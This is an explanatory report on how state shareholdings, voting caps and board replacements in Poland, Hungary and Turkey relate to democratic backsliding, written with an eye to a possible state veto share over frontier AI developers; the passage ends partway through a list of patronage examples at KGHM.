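# State shareholdings and democratic backsliding in Hungary, Poland and Turkey, and what they imply for a state veto over AI developers

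## State stakes in companies and the three governments

Governments own shares in companies to keep a power grid or a coal mine running, to collect dividends, or because an earlier government sold only part of a firm. In Poland, Hungary and Turkey, the shares were also useful to ruling parties that were weakening courts, media and elections. Whoever controlled the state's shareholder votes could choose who ran some of the country's largest energy firms, banks and telecom operators. Those people decided who got jobs there, which newspapers got the firms' advertising and which businesses got loans.

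Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of fair elections, free media and independent institutions by an elected government. Hungary after 2010 is the usual example. It remained a parliamentary democracy on paper, but Media Pluralism Monitor's *Hungary 2026* (2026) recounts that researchers spent a decade warning about the trend. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, uses "backsliding" only for a decline that starts in a democracy and "regression" for an autocracy that gets worse.

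A state-controlled company is one whose board the government can in practice choose, whether or not it owns most of the shares. Orlen, the Polish oil and fuel company, is state-controlled even though the treasury owns less than half of it. Patronage means giving jobs or money controlled by the state in return for political loyalty, such as a paid seat for a party activist on a supervisory board (the body that oversees the executives). Partisan turnover occurs when a rival party or coalition takes over the government, as in Poland in December 2023. A veto share, or golden share, is often a single share that lets the state block specified decisions without owning much of the company. For example, a ministry that sells the rest of its shares in a gas network might keep one so that it can block a sale of the pipelines.

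*State Capitalism in Poland* (Kozarzewski and Bałtowski, 2022) describes an understanding among Poland's main parties, in place by the mid-1990s, that the election winner was entitled to the board seats in state companies. Each new coalition replaced board members en masse. The losers accepted this, apparently because every governing party knew it would eventually be in opposition again. The practice therefore predates Law and Justice, the party that governed from 2015, though Piątek (2023), in *The illiberal model of state capitalism in Poland*, judges that it clearly intensified after that party's victory.

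### Why the state kept its shares

Poland sold state enterprises quickly at first. In the 1990s almost anyone could buy a shop or a small service firm, and employees took over many medium-sized enterprises. The government sought strategic investors for the large ones, and these were usually foreign because Poland was short of capital. Kozarzewski (2025), in *Institutional Aspects of the Unfinished Privatization in Poland*, dates the fastest sales to between 1997 and about 2000. After that, ministers still turned state enterprises into joint-stock companies, the legal step before a sale, but increasingly did not sell them.

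Poland then turned to what economists call reluctant privatization, in which the government takes investors' money without giving up control of the company. It can sell only a minority of the shares, or it can sell more and keep control through clauses in the company's articles, such as a cap on other shareholders' votes. Kozarzewski finds that governments after 2000 handled virtually every large enterprise in one of these two ways. Politicians accepted sales mainly when public finances were in trouble, and later they learned to draw dividends from the companies instead. In 2015, the last year of the government before Law and Justice, privatization brought in 3.7% of the planned revenue, although the plan was already the most modest since the end of communism.

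Law and Justice officially ended privatization in 2016 and even removed the word from legal language, but little privatization was still taking place by then. It is more informative that the state assets minister in the coalition that later replaced the party confirmed the new government had no plans to privatize in any sector.

Polish parties that disagree about much else agree on keeping companies in state hands. In public, politicians said that some firms were strategic, that foreign owners might not act in Poland's interest, and that the state could steer development better than liberals had believed. Kozarzewski and Bałtowski trace the "strategic" argument to the early 1990s, when governments restricted sales in coal, sugar, petrol, steel and banking and brought firms in those industries back under central control, officially to restructure them before selling them. Kozarzewski thinks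 the stronger reason was rents, meaning the income, posts and influence that politicians could draw from the companies. A sale spreads small benefits over the whole public, while keeping the company gives large benefits to a small group of politicians, officials and employees, who therefore have a strong reason to resist a sale.

He acknowledges that his essay is an interpretation, not a measurement, and he wrote the first version for a bank-funded seminar on the need for privatization. But the state's portfolio includes small manufacturers and wholesalers, which are hard to explain on strategic grounds.

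Kozarzewski names only Poland and Hungary as post-communist EU members where the government's hold on companies grew back substantially. Turkey never had a communist economy, and its governments sold many state firms in the 2000s. Much of what the state kept, including large banks and stakes in telecoms, energy and transport, now belongs to a single holding company, the Turkey Wealth Fund, which the president has chaired since 2018.

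### How much the three states own

Polish government agencies controlled 402 companies at the end of 2024, according to Kozarzewski's count from official lists. That count slightly overstates the state's control, because the state held 10% or less of 113 of the companies, and almost a quarter of the 402 were inactive, in liquidation or bankrupt. State ownership covers 9–10% of the non-financial enterprise sector when measured by employment, sales or contribution to GDP, or 15–16% if indirect control is included.

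Those numbers are modest for a country with a reputation for state capitalism, but the state's companies are concentrated among the very largest. In 2019 seven of the ten biggest enterprises by sales were state companies, and they made about three quarters of the ten's combined sales. Only 48 of the 500 biggest were state companies, but they made nearly a third of that group's sales. A party that wins a Polish election therefore gets few companies, but they include most of the ten biggest.

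Comparisons between countries are rougher, because no one has comparable figures for state companies' share of GDP. Kozarzewski uses two substitutes. The first is an OECD score from 0 to 6, based on how many of 24 sectors have at least one firm that the government controls, either directly or through special voting rights. Poland scored 4.75 in 2023, the highest in the EU, where the average was 2.25. Among all the countries in the OECD's data, only China scored higher, at 5.76. Hungary scored 2.78.

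The second substitute measure reverses the order, placing Hungary above Poland in state ownership. V-Dem asks experts how much of a country's valuable capital the state owns or directly controls, on a scale from 0 (virtually all of it) to 4 (very little). For 2024, Hungary scored 2.14 and Poland 2.83, against an EU average of 3.09. Both measures can be right, because the Polish state is present in more industries while the Hungarian state, in the experts' judgement, holds more of the capital. Kozarzewski's comparison omits Turkey but includes Sweden, which scored 2.60. Sweden therefore has more state ownership than Poland by this measure, yet it is one of the most democratic countries in the world, so a large state portfolio is not a warning sign by itself.

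### Who governed, and when

**Poland.** Civic Platform, a centre-right party, governed with the agrarian Polish People's Party from 2007 to 2015. Andrzej Duda, the candidate of Law and Justice, a socially conservative party led by Jarosław Kaczyński, won the presidency in May 2015. In the parliamentary election that October, the party won 37.6% of the vote, which gave it 235 of 460 seats and allowed it to form the first one-party government since 1989. Freedom House's *Nations in Transit 2016* (2016) reports that by the end of the year the new majority had effectively annulled the election of five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, given politicians more say over appointments in public media, and terminated the contracts of all senior civil servants. It did this through ordinary legislation because it was 72 seats short of the number needed to amend the constitution. Kaczyński made the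 main decisions but held no government office. Law and Justice won again in 2019 and lost its majority on 15 October 2023. Donald Tusk of Civic Platform formed a broad coalition government that December.

**Hungary.** Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, allied with the Christian Democratic KDNP, governed from 2010 to 2026. Nord and colleagues report that his government gradually removed checks on the executive, undermined the quality of elections and severely restricted the press. On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party won about 71% of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution, and Fidesz–KDNP fell to about 26%, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Regulatory Updates from Hungary* (2026). Parliament elected Tisza's Péter Magyar prime minister on 9 May, and his ministers took office on 12 May.

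Magyar called on the holders of the highest constitutional offices, including the president of the republic and the president of the Supreme Court, to resign by 31 May or face removal. His ministers initially differed on state ownership. The economy minister, a former Shell executive, wanted less state intervention in markets, while the defence minister wanted the state to own more of the defence industry.

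**Turkey.** The Justice and Development Party (AKP) won the parliamentary election of November 2002 and has governed ever since. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became prime minister in 2003 and president in 2014. In a 2017 referendum, voters narrowly approved a new constitutional order that abolished the office of prime minister and gave executive power to the president. It took full effect after the 2018 elections.

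### How a democracy index scores them

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. It combines an electoral part (free and fair elections, free media, freedom to organise) with a liberal part (courts and a legislature that can check the executive, and equal civil liberties). Nord and colleagues give these scores for 2025, in the edition of March 2026:

| Country | Index and world rank | Electoral part | Liberal part | Regime type | Direction |
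|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.64 (36th) | 0.77 | 0.83 | Electoral democracy | Up 0.228 since 2022 |
| Hungary | 0.32 (94th) | 0.42 | 0.67 | Electoral autocracy | Down 0.451 since 2009 |
| Turkey | 0.11 (140th) | 0.29 | 0.23 | Electoral autocracy | Decline has ended at a low level |

The scores rest on expert judgement, but the gaps between the three countries are far larger than the stated margins of error.

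Hungary's V-Dem score in 2009, calculated from the reported changes, was about 0.77, and the country was then a liberal democracy. It has since fallen further than any other country whose current decline did not follow a recent spell of democratization. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning that it held multiparty elections but the vote, the media and the freedom to organise fell short of democratic standards. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) rated it more favourably, at 65 out of 100 and "Partly Free". The V-Dem scores stop at the end of 2025, about three months before Hungarian voters removed Fidesz from power. A ruling party can evidently still lose in an electoral autocracy, which is a reason to be careful about treating Turkey's backsliding as permanent.

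Poland's V-Dem score was about 0.41 in 2022, a little above Hungary's three years later. The decline was recent. On Freedom House's older scale, where 1 is best and 7 is worst, Poland had improved slightly from 2.36 in the 2007 edition to 2.21 in the 2015 edition, then slipped to 2.32 because of Law and Justice's first weeks in office. The V-Dem score has risen considerably since the 2023 election but remains below its 2015 level, and Nord and colleagues note that some of what the previous government left behind has been hard to undo. They count Poland among the countries that reversed their decline before democracy broke down.

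They list Turkey, along with Russia, among the countries where the decline stopped because it had succeeded: the government had established a stable autocracy.

### Turnover in two countries and not the third

Poland and Hungary have had a change of ruling party, while Turkey has had the same one since 2002. In Poland and Hungary, we can therefore see what a rival government keeps when it takes over the shares, board seats and special rights. The evidence is uneven, because Tusk's coalition has governed for about three years and Magyar's government for about seven months, and Magyar can rewrite the constitution.

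In Turkey, unlike in Poland, a single party has held the state's shares for more than two decades. Polish parties tolerated each other's board purges because they expected to lose power and win it back. A party that does not expect to lose has less reason to care what its successors could do with the same powers.

If a government created a veto share in a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general AI models), every later government would inherit it, including those led by parties that the share's creators distrust. Poland and Hungary offer evidence of what new governments do with the powers over companies that they inherit, and Turkey offers evidence of what one party can do with such powers when no rival takes them over.

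## How a minority stake gives a government control of a company

In July 2022 the Polish treasury owned about 27.5% of Orlen, Poland's largest company, but in practice could choose who ran the company. A count of majority-owned firms would have put Orlen in the private sector. To account for such companies, *Formal and real ownership structure of the Polish economy* (Bałtowski and Kozarzewski, 2016) separates the state's formal share of the economy, which covers only companies where it owns a majority, from its real share, which also includes companies it controls with a smaller stake. Control without a majority is common among the biggest firms. By Kozarzewski and Bałtowski's count, at the end of 2020 the government controlled 11 of the 20 companies in the Warsaw exchange's main index but owned more than half of only four.

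A government's control through a minority stake depends on how many other shareholders turn up to vote against it, and on the company's articles of association, the internal rules that set out what each shareholder may do.

### Money, votes and appointments

Shares can give their owner dividends, votes and sometimes a right to appoint people directly. A government could hold any one of these without the others.

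Dividends are the simplest benefit of a shareholding. Orlen's annual meeting on 9 June 2026 approved a dividend of 8 złoty a share (ORLEN, 2026), which earned the treasury about 4.6 billion złoty on its 579 million shares. A passive stake of the same size would have earned the same amount but given the government no say in who ran the company.

Votes give the owner that say, because the shareholders' meeting elects most of the supervisory board. An Orlen share normally carries one vote.

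A right to appoint lets a government fill board seats without a shareholder vote. Poland's treasury may appoint and remove one member of Orlen's supervisory board, and the office that exercises its shareholder rights also appoints one member of the management board. Both rights last as long as the treasury owns at least one share. The company, then called PKN ORLEN, described the same two seats in its report for 2019, so governments before and after the 2023 election have had them. The Turkey Wealth Fund also has board rights at the telecom operator Turkcell.

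Two seats do not give the government control of Orlen, whose supervisory board has 6 to 15 members and whose management board has 5 to 11. But Orlen cannot sell or pledge its shares in Naftoport, an oil terminal company, or in the salt-mining company Solino unless the treasury's appointee on the supervisory board votes in favour. A government that had sold all but one of its Orlen shares could still block those sales.

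### From a stake to a dismissed chief executive

The Polish government has to go through Orlen's shareholders' meeting and then its supervisory board to fire the chief executive, whose formal title is president of the management board.

A government with a minority stake starts by calling a shareholders' meeting. Under PKN ORLEN's current articles, the Polish treasury can demand one however few shares it owns, while other shareholders need 5% of the capital between them. The version of PKN ORLEN's *Articles of Association* that followed a merger vote in July 2022 contained no such exception, so the state's privileges have grown since then. At PKO Bank Polski, Poland's largest bank, the state assets minister requested the meeting of 25 August 2025 (PKO Bank Polski, *Extraordinary General Meeting*, 2025). Three days before the meeting, the treasury nominated two candidates for the supervisory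 board (PKO Bank Polski, *Submission of candidates for Supervisory Board Members by a shareholder*, 2025).

At Orlen's shareholder meeting, shareholders can vote to remove supervisory board members at any time and elect others. They also choose the board's chair, who has the casting vote in a tie. A resolution needs more than half of the votes cast. Abstentions count as votes cast, so they make it harder for the government to reach a majority. Private investors who don't attend reduce the number of votes the government needs.

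Finally, the supervisory board dismisses the chief executive and appoints a successor. Dismissing a chief executive mid-term requires the votes of two thirds of all board members. On a nine-member board, the treasury's own appointee and five members elected by the shareholders' meeting are enough. The rule protects a chief executive against a narrow majority on the existing board, but it offers little protection against a shareholder who can replace the board at a single meeting.

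PKO Bank Polski also has the two-thirds rule. Under its *Articles of Association*, a supervisory board elected for a new term cannot dismiss managers at its first meeting and must wait at least seven days before holding a second.

Under both companies' articles, the management board also cannot include employees of political parties, staff of parliamentary offices or people who sit on a party body with power to represent the party. The articles do not exclude ordinary party members or friends of a minister who have a degree and the required work experience. Such rules have evidently not stopped the mass replacements that follow a change of government.

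### A voting cap that spares the state

Orlen's articles limit each shareholder to 10% of the company's total votes, however many shares it owns. The cap does not apply to the treasury, the treasury's subsidiaries, or a bank that holds shares for investors in depositary receipts. Linked shareholders count as one. A shareholder that refuses to disclose such links can cast only one vote until it does.

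If a private investor had bought 30% of Orlen while the state held 27.5%, the investor would have owned more than the state but could have voted only 10% of the company's shares. If nobody else had attended the shareholder meeting, the state would have cast 27.5 of every 37.5 votes, or 73%.

The cap was in the 2022 articles and is still in the full text that shareholders adopted in June 2026. The amendment they passed at the same meeting, which a court registered on 17 August, concerned the company's list of business activities (ORLEN, 2026). Donald Tusk's government cast most of the votes at that meeting and left in place a privilege that Law and Justice had also enjoyed.

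The cap does not currently reduce the votes of any large Orlen shareholder. The biggest shareholders after the treasury are two pension fund managers with 5.89% and 5%, according to Simply Wall St's *Orlen Ownership*. The cap works mainly by deterring rivals, since few investors would pay for a 30% stake if they could vote only a third of it. It does not by itself give the state a majority.

Another clause would protect the state if it sold shares. Once the treasury's stake falls below 49%, shareholders need 80% of the votes cast to split up the company, move its registered office abroad or sell its oil and gas exploration business. The treasury could then block any of these decisions with just over a fifth of the votes cast, without owning a veto share.

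PKO Bank Polski has a similar 10% cap. Its articles exempt shareholders who already had more than 10% of the votes when the cap came in, and in its 2013 report the bank identified these as the treasury and the state development bank BGK. The cap lapses if the treasury's stake falls below 5%.

The bank's articles also give special rights to whichever shareholder can cast the most votes. That shareholder sets the size of the supervisory board, between 5 and 13 members, and appoints its chair. It alone may nominate candidates for a reserved number of seats, which the articles calculate as

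*L* = 13 × *U*,

where *U* is its fraction of the share capital. The result is rounded up and cannot exceed eight. The treasury owns 29.43% of the bank, so 13 × 0.2943 gives 3.83, or four seats. That is less than a third of a 13-member board but four fifths of a five-member one, and the treasury chooses the size. The shareholders' meeting must still elect the nominees.

The articles do not assign these rights to the state by name, so a private investor could in theory acquire them, but the cap makes that very difficult. On a plain reading, an investor who bought 40% of PKO could still vote only 10%, so the treasury would still have the most votes and keep the nominations and the chair.

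GPW, the company that runs the Warsaw Stock Exchange, also has a 10% voting cap that exempts the treasury, and some of its shares carry two votes each. According to *Controlling Rights and Restrictions of Rights from Shares*, in GPW's report for 2017, such shares gave the treasury 51.76% of all votes. With one vote each, they would have given it about 35%. The shareholders' meeting elects the exchange's president directly, so the treasury could choose one without going through the supervisory board.

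### The arithmetic of attendance

Shareholders who do not attend a meeting, in person or through a representative, do not vote. When every share present carries one vote and the cap reduces nobody's total, the state's share of the votes cast is its stake divided by attendance:

state's share of votes cast = state's stake ÷ share of capital present

The state has a majority on its own when its stake is more than half of the capital represented at a shareholder meeting. If 70% of the capital is represented, any stake above 35% is enough.

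Attendance at the Orlen meeting of 21 July 2022 was 71.50% of the capital, according to the published resolutions (PKN ORLEN, 2022), and Kozarzewski and Bałtowski give the state's stake as 27.5%. For June 2026, ORLEN reported attendance of 77.29%, and Simply Wall St lists the treasury with 579,310,079 shares, or 49.9% of the total in the articles of association. PKO Bank Polski itself publishes the state's share of the votes in its *List of shareholders holding at least 5% of the number of votes*, for the meetings of August 2025 (2025) and June 2026 (2026). The last column of the table shows how much support the state still needed from the other shareholders present.

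| Meeting | Capital present | State's stake | State's share of votes cast | Share of the other votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlen, July 2022 | 71.50% | 27.5% | 38.5% | about 19% |
| PKO, August 2025 | 70.95% | 29.43% | 41.5% | about 15% |
| PKO, June 2026 | 74.95% | 29.43% | 39.3% | about 18% |
| Orlen, June 2026 | 77.29% | 49.9% | 64.6% | none |

In July 2022 the state held less than 40% of the votes present at Orlen's shareholder meeting, so the other shareholders could have outvoted it if they had united. To win, it needed roughly one in five of their votes.

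At Orlen's July 2022 meeting, 98% of the votes were in favour of merging with Lotos, another state-controlled refiner. If the treasury voted all its shares, it supplied about 118 million of the 300.5 million votes for the merger, and other shareholders supplied about 183 million. Abstentions came to 5.3 million votes, and only 36 votes were against. Private investors may have thought the merger was good for the share price, or they may have seen no point in opposing the government.

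Kozarzewski and Bałtowski think that 30–40% of the shares is usually enough for control on the Polish market, where relatively few shares trade freely and institutional investors are important. The state's stake in Orlen was below that range. They report that at a few Orlen meetings, when many private shareholders signed up to attend, the government had to look for allies among investment funds. It therefore controlled the company only as long as the other large investors were scattered or compliant.

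The same is true of PKO today. In June 2026 the two largest pension fund groups cast 9.38% and 7.87% of the votes. The treasury would have fallen just short of a majority with the support of only one of them, but would have had 56.5% with both.

The Polish state no longer needs the support of other shareholders to control Orlen. In 2022 Orlen bought Lotos and then the gas company PGNiG, paying with new Orlen shares. Because the treasury had large holdings in both firms, its stake in Orlen rose to 49.9%. Other shareholders could now outvote it only if virtually all of them attended and opposed it.

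A vote in June 2026 on the board's pay report shows the difference. About 180 million votes went against the report, or 57% of the non-treasury votes at the meeting, but it still passed with 80% of the total. The ballot was secret, but if the treasury voted its shares as a block, it must have voted in favour, because its 579 million votes exceed the total cast against.

### MOL, where the cap binds the state too

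Hungary's oil company MOL also has a 10% voting cap, but its *Articles of Association* (2022) contain no exception for the state. Only institutions that hold shares on behalf of others are exempt, and only if the investors behind them respect the limit. A government with about 25% of MOL's shares could therefore cast only 10% of the votes. It would collect dividends on all its shares, but more than half of them would give it no votes.

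The cap has a large effect even when many shareholders stay away. Suppose attendance is 71.5%, as at Orlen's 2022 meeting, the state owns 25%, and no other shareholder is above the cap. Without a cap, the state would cast 35% of the votes. Under MOL's rule, its 25% stake would count as 10%, the other shareholders present would keep their 46.5%, and the state would cast about 18% of the votes.

The cap also applies to groups of shareholders. MOL adds together the votes of owners who vote jointly or are under common control, and limits the total to 10%. A government that divided its shares among several owners could avoid the cap only if MOL treated those owners as independent. This matters for the foundations that later received state shares in MOL.

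Dismissing MOL's leadership is also much slower. The company has no equivalent of the Polish route through the supervisory board: its board of directors, with up to 11 members, appoints the chief executive. Shareholders need three quarters of the votes to dismiss a director. They can dismiss only one at a time, and must then wait three months before dismissing another. To remove six of eleven directors this way would take at least 15 months, even for a shareholder who won every vote. (MOL also has a single "B" share with veto rights over some of these decisions.)

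A Polish government with 27.5% of Orlen could hope to change the supervisory board at one meeting, with modest help from other investors. A Hungarian government with 25% of MOL would have had less than half as many votes at a similar turnout, and would have needed more than a year to dismiss a majority of the directors. Because the two stakes differ by only 2.5 percentage points, nearly all of the difference in power comes from the companies' articles of association.

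## Replacing company boards and placing supporters in Poland

Law and Justice followed the Polish custom of replacing state companies' boards after an election victory, but did it faster and more thoroughly than its predecessors. Donald Tusk's coalition then removed nearly all the board members it inherited from Law and Justice. Both governments could do most of this legally. Whether such replacements count as democratic backsliding or ordinary spoils of an election depends on what else a government does at the same time.

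### Seventeen years of board changes

Polish joint-stock companies must report everyone who joins or leaves their boards to the National Court Register, which opened in 2001. *Rent-seeking by politicians in state-owned enterprises* (Totleben, Szarzec and Kardziejonek, 2019) uses these entries up to 2017, matched to a commercial database of company owners. It excludes sports clubs, because match results drive their sackings, as well as companies in liquidation and companies that had moved between private and state ownership. Of the remaining 3,525 companies, 369 counted as state-owned because the state held more than 25% of the shares. The state held a majority in 307 of these.

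The economists counted 112,338 changes in these companies, where one change means one person joining or leaving a board. The average state company had 0.32 changes a month and the average private company 0.17. Replacing one person normally counts as two changes, so the average state company replaced about two board members a year and the average private company about one. State companies made appointments to supervisory boards at almost twice the private rate, and to management boards at a rate 69% higher.

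Board turnover did not depend on whether the state had a majority. The published counts imply that companies in which the state held between 25% and 50% also averaged 0.32 changes a month. Politicians evidently could change boards as easily where the state had control without a majority as where it owned most of the shares.

The timing suggests a political cause. The monthly average for private companies never rose above 0.38, while the average for state companies ranged from 0.10 to 1.11. The state companies' average was highest after general elections, when it exceeded 0.6, and Totleben and colleagues report that this happened regardless of which party won.

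Changes also became more frequent before most elections, when there was no new government to explain them. The economists attribute this increase to severance pay. A governing party that expects to lose can dismiss its own appointees, who collect severance, and give their seats to other supporters. If the rival party wins and dismisses these replacements, they collect severance too, so the party has rewarded two people with one seat. This is a conjecture, because the register doesn't record payments or motives. An outgoing government may also replace managers to protect a policy. bne IntelliNews' *Poland's new government ups campaign to take control at state companies* (2015) reports that Civic Platform installed new managers at the power company Tauron in November 2015, after losing the election, to advance its plan for rescuing the coal industry.

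The 2011 election was the exception, with no major changes to company boards. Civic Platform won again and Tusk remained prime minister, which Totleben and colleagues think the party probably expected. This suggests that the waves of replacements come from a change of party, or the fear of one, rather than from elections themselves.

These rates are per company, not per seat, so they exaggerate the instability of individual jobs if state companies have larger boards. *Zróżnicowanie składów zarządów i rad nadzorczych polskich spółek akcyjnych* (2022) gives some evidence of this exaggeration. It describes board members at 6,489 Polish joint-stock companies over the same years and puts the average term of a management board at two years and three months, and only several days less in state companies. But board size cannot explain why the changes cluster around elections. The 2019 sample also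 omits banks and insurers, where some of the best-known replacements took place.

Szarzec, Totleben and Piątek (2022), in *How Do Politicians Capture a State?*, extended the analysis to about 12,000 joint-stock companies and presented it as a study of party patronage. They again found more turnover in state companies than in private ones, and estimated that changes peak an average of three months after a new government forms. Supervisory boards change earlier than management boards because a government usually has to replace the supervisory board first.

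Szarzec and colleagues conclude that politicians have captured part of the state. The register supports a narrower claim, because it records when people joined and left but not which party they belonged to. A government that replaced every manager with a nonpartisan expert would produce the same peak in turnover. The evidence that parties placed their supporters comes mainly from newspapers, which examined who was appointed.

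### Nearly all the chief executives in five months

The newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* examined the 32 largest state companies and calculated what share of their chief executives each government replaced in its first half-year. Kopińska (2018), in *Stanowiska publiczne jako łup polityczny* ("Public posts as political spoils"), a report for the Batory Foundation in Warsaw, gives the results:

| Government | Chief executives replaced |
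|---|---|
| Democratic Left Alliance, early 2000s | 55.5% |
| Law and Justice, from 2005 | 46.6% |
| Civic Platform, from 2007 | 56.3% |
| Civic Platform, re-elected in 2011 | 20.3% |
| Law and Justice, from 2015 | 96.9%, in five months |

Before 2015, a new governing party would replace about half of the chief executives in its first six months. Law and Justice then replaced all but one of them in five months. The exception was Zbigniew Jagiełło, who ran PKO Bank Polski from 2009 to 2021.

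Polish media expected a purge of state companies before the new Law and Justice government took office. bne IntelliNews' *Swift bloodbath reportedly on the way at Polish state companies* (2015) relayed unconfirmed reports that the party would remove executives faster and more widely than usual, especially those who had run privatizations or resisted paying to rescue coal mines. By 3 December 2015 the treasury had replaced four of the eight supervisory board members at Tauron and some at the power companies Enea and Energa. The heads of the Warsaw Stock Exchange and the railway group PKP had already resigned.

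*Puls Biznesu*, a business daily, counted more than 2,500 changes on the management and supervisory boards of state companies between October 2015 and the end of January 2018, or roughly 90 a month. In 2012, after almost five years of coalition government by Civic Platform and the Polish People's Party, it had named 400 people linked to each party who had jobs in state institutions and companies, including politicians' relatives and acquaintances. In January 2017, about 14 months after Law and Justice took office, the paper named 1,000 of that party's appointees. The length of such lists depends on how hard the reporters looked, but the 2017 list was longer after a much shorter time in power.

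Law and Justice also kept replacing its own appointees. Kopińska notes that the copper miner KGHM, the refiner Lotos, the coal company JSW and Enea each changed chief executive twice between December 2015 and July 2017. In June 2017 *Rzeczpospolita*'s index of turnover stood at almost 46%, nearly double the level under earlier governments at the same point in their terms.

Another round of replacements followed when Mateusz Morawiecki became prime minister in December 2017. By June 2018, nine state-controlled companies had changed chief executive, according to Reuters (Koper, 2018). One of those dismissed was Wojciech Jasiński, the head of Orlen and an ally of the party leader, Jarosław Kaczyński. Two government sources said he was dismissed partly because he refused to fire colleagues associated with Civic Platform and was reluctant to invest in a nuclear power plant. KGHM took more than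 three months to find a new chief executive, which a source in the energy ministry blamed on a fight between "three or maybe even four groups" in the party.

These dismissals look more like a contest among ministers for control of each company than a new owner getting rid of the old owner's managers. For example, PZU's *Composition of the parent company's Supervisory Board* records that on a single day in April 2017, the minister of development and finance dismissed one member of the insurer's supervisory board and appointed another, while the shareholders' meeting dismissed one and elected two. The board had a new chair the next day. According to press accounts that Kopińska cites, Morawiecki, then the minister, had at first filled the board as he wished, including with the head of his ministry's political office, but later had to share it with the prime minister, Beata Szydło.

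Szydło's government set up a council to vet candidates for company boards in February 2017. The prime minister and two other ministers each chose three of its nine members. The council approved 491 candidates in roughly its first six months, and the prime minister's office told journalists that only 20 had failed to win approval. Ministers could also bypass the council. For example, state-controlled PKO Bank Polski, rather than the ministry that oversaw the Warsaw Stock Exchange, nominated two candidates for the exchange's supervisory board. Neither had experience in capital markets.

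### Tusk's promise and the lottery company

Before the 2023 election, Tusk's Civic Coalition, the alliance led by Civic Platform, published 100 pledges. Pledge 68 was to dismiss every member of the supervisory and management boards of companies with state shareholdings and recruit new members transparently, based on competence rather than family or party connections. Tusk had promised to sweep away corruption "with an iron broom" (Central European Times, 2024).

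His ministers largely kept the first half of the pledge. In September 2024 Jakub Jaworowski, the state assets minister, told TVP Info (2024), a public news channel, that the government had replaced about 98% of key managers. TVP Info also reported that more than 700 people had lost their posts on the boards of companies in the Industrial Development Agency's group. They had joined the boards between 2015 and 2023, and most had links to Law and Justice circles.

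The new government replaced managers more slowly than Law and Justice had. According to Emerging Europe's *Poland's state-owned enterprises need genuine reform, not more politicking*, *Rzeczpospolita*'s index stood at 61.4 in mid-April 2024, four months after Tusk took office, compared with 100 in April 2016. (Kopińska takes a slightly different figure for April 2016, 96.9%, from the same newspaper, but both mean almost complete replacement.) Jaworowski's figure was close to 100% only five months after the 2024 reading, so Tusk's coalition ended up replacing about as many of its opponents' managers as Law and Justice had.

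It is less clear whether the jobs have since become more secure. *State-owned enterprises*, a January 2026 analysis by the Polish news site XYZ, covers nearly 30 large companies. All but the airline LOT replaced the chief executive they had at the change of government, and LOT dismissed its chief executive in December 2024 but reinstated him three months later. XYZ counted 12 more changes after this initial round, or one every two months. It compares this with one every 20 days during Law and Justice's first term.

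That comparison probably makes Tusk's government look better than it should. The two-month figure excludes the initial replacements and all acting chief executives, and XYZ does not say whether the 20-day figure also excludes them or covers the same companies. With the initial replacements included, there were about 40 changes in 25 months, or roughly one every 19 days. If the 20-day figure includes the purge of 2015–16, there has been little improvement by this measure.

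More encouragingly, the analysis found no further change of chief executive at Orlen and the big banks after early 2024. But three people have held the job at PZU since October 2023, or as many as six counting acting heads. The rail freight company PKP Cargo had four changes at the top, and its supervisory board removed a chief executive, who had been chosen in an open competition, after less than a year and without giving reasons.

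The second half of the pledge is harder to check. The fact-checking organisation Demagog asked how many companies had replaced their entire boards, and how many had done so without competitions. The ministry's communications director, Kuk (2024), gave no number. He replied that the law requires no competition for supervisory boards, and that for management boards it depends on each company's articles of association. Holding a competition also does not guarantee a fair selection. Tauron appointed new board members within two weeks of announcing a competition, before the interview period had ended, and some of them had worked at the company before.

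The clearest breach of the pledge was at Totalizator Sportowy, the state lottery company. In September 2024 the news website Onet examined 13 new regional directors, who earned up to 20,000 złoty (€4,656) a month. It found that the company had held no open competitions and that most of the 13 had links to Civic Platform, the Polish People's Party or The Left, all members of the governing coalition (Notes from Poland, 2024). Four were local councillors. The company denied any irregularities.

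A month earlier, the Ministry of State Assets (2024) had answered a parliamentary question about staff changes at Totalizator by stressing that the treasury has only a shareholder's rights, within strict legal limits. Once the story broke, those rights were enough for Jaworowski to intervene. Vixio's *Polish National Lottery Dismisses Its President Over Political Appointments* reports that he announced the dismissal of the company's president for "failing to comply with the highest standards". The minister's distance from the company had let him treat the appointments as somebody else's decision until they became a scandal.

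Regional directors do not sit on the board, so statistics on board turnover exclude them. Such cases also rarely break the law. Poland's state audit office (NIK, 2017) examined Totalizator during Law and Justice's first term and judged that appointees to its boards had the required qualifications and were chosen in line with the rules. The legal requirements are loose enough for a party to meet them with its own members.

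XYZ found party appointees at the top of a few other companies. Under Law and Justice, one of the party's former digital ministers ran the National Food Group. His successor is a Polish People's Party politician who stood for parliament in 2023. The man chosen to run the regional railway company Polregio had worked in a minister's political office during an earlier Tusk government. He held the job for only 16 months. XYZ judges that most companies chose experienced managers, but some of these managers had run state companies under Civic Platform before 2015, so experience and party connections are hard to separate.

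In October 2024, Law and Justice (PiS), now in opposition, published its own list of 100 people linked to the coalition who sat on state company boards, according to 300Polityka's *PiS Presents List of 100 Individuals Linked to Ruling Coalition* (2024). The list is partisan, and "linked" can mean many things. Jaworowski admitted that people had phoned him to ask for board jobs for acquaintances, and said that his role was to prevent such appointments.

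### What a post was worth

Pay at the largest companies was high enough to matter to a party's supporters. NIK lists seven companies that the old statutory limit on managers' pay did not cover from 2011, including Orlen, KGHM, PZU and PKO Bank Polski. Law and Justice introduced a new limit in 2016, but it still allowed pay of up to 15 times the average monthly business-sector wage at the largest firms.

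According to a newspaper tally that Kopińska cites, companies spent at least 45 million złoty on severance and compensation for dismissed managers in 2016, mostly to remove managers appointed under the previous coalition. PZU's former chief executive received 1.35 million złoty for agreeing not to work for competitors. Orlen's board members could expect between 6 and 12 months' pay. Private shareholders bore part of these costs, although they had not asked for the changes.

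The number of jobs was much larger than the number of board seats, because large companies have subsidiaries. KGHM had 32. Kopińska describes what successive governments did with them:

- Under the Democratic Left Alliance, the interior minister's son, then in his twenties, worked at a subsidiary as a representative for international contacts. The wife and two sons of one of the party's members of parliament also had jobs in the group.
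- Under the first Law and Justice government, party members joined the subsidiaries, and the wife of the party's spokesman got a job at headquarters.
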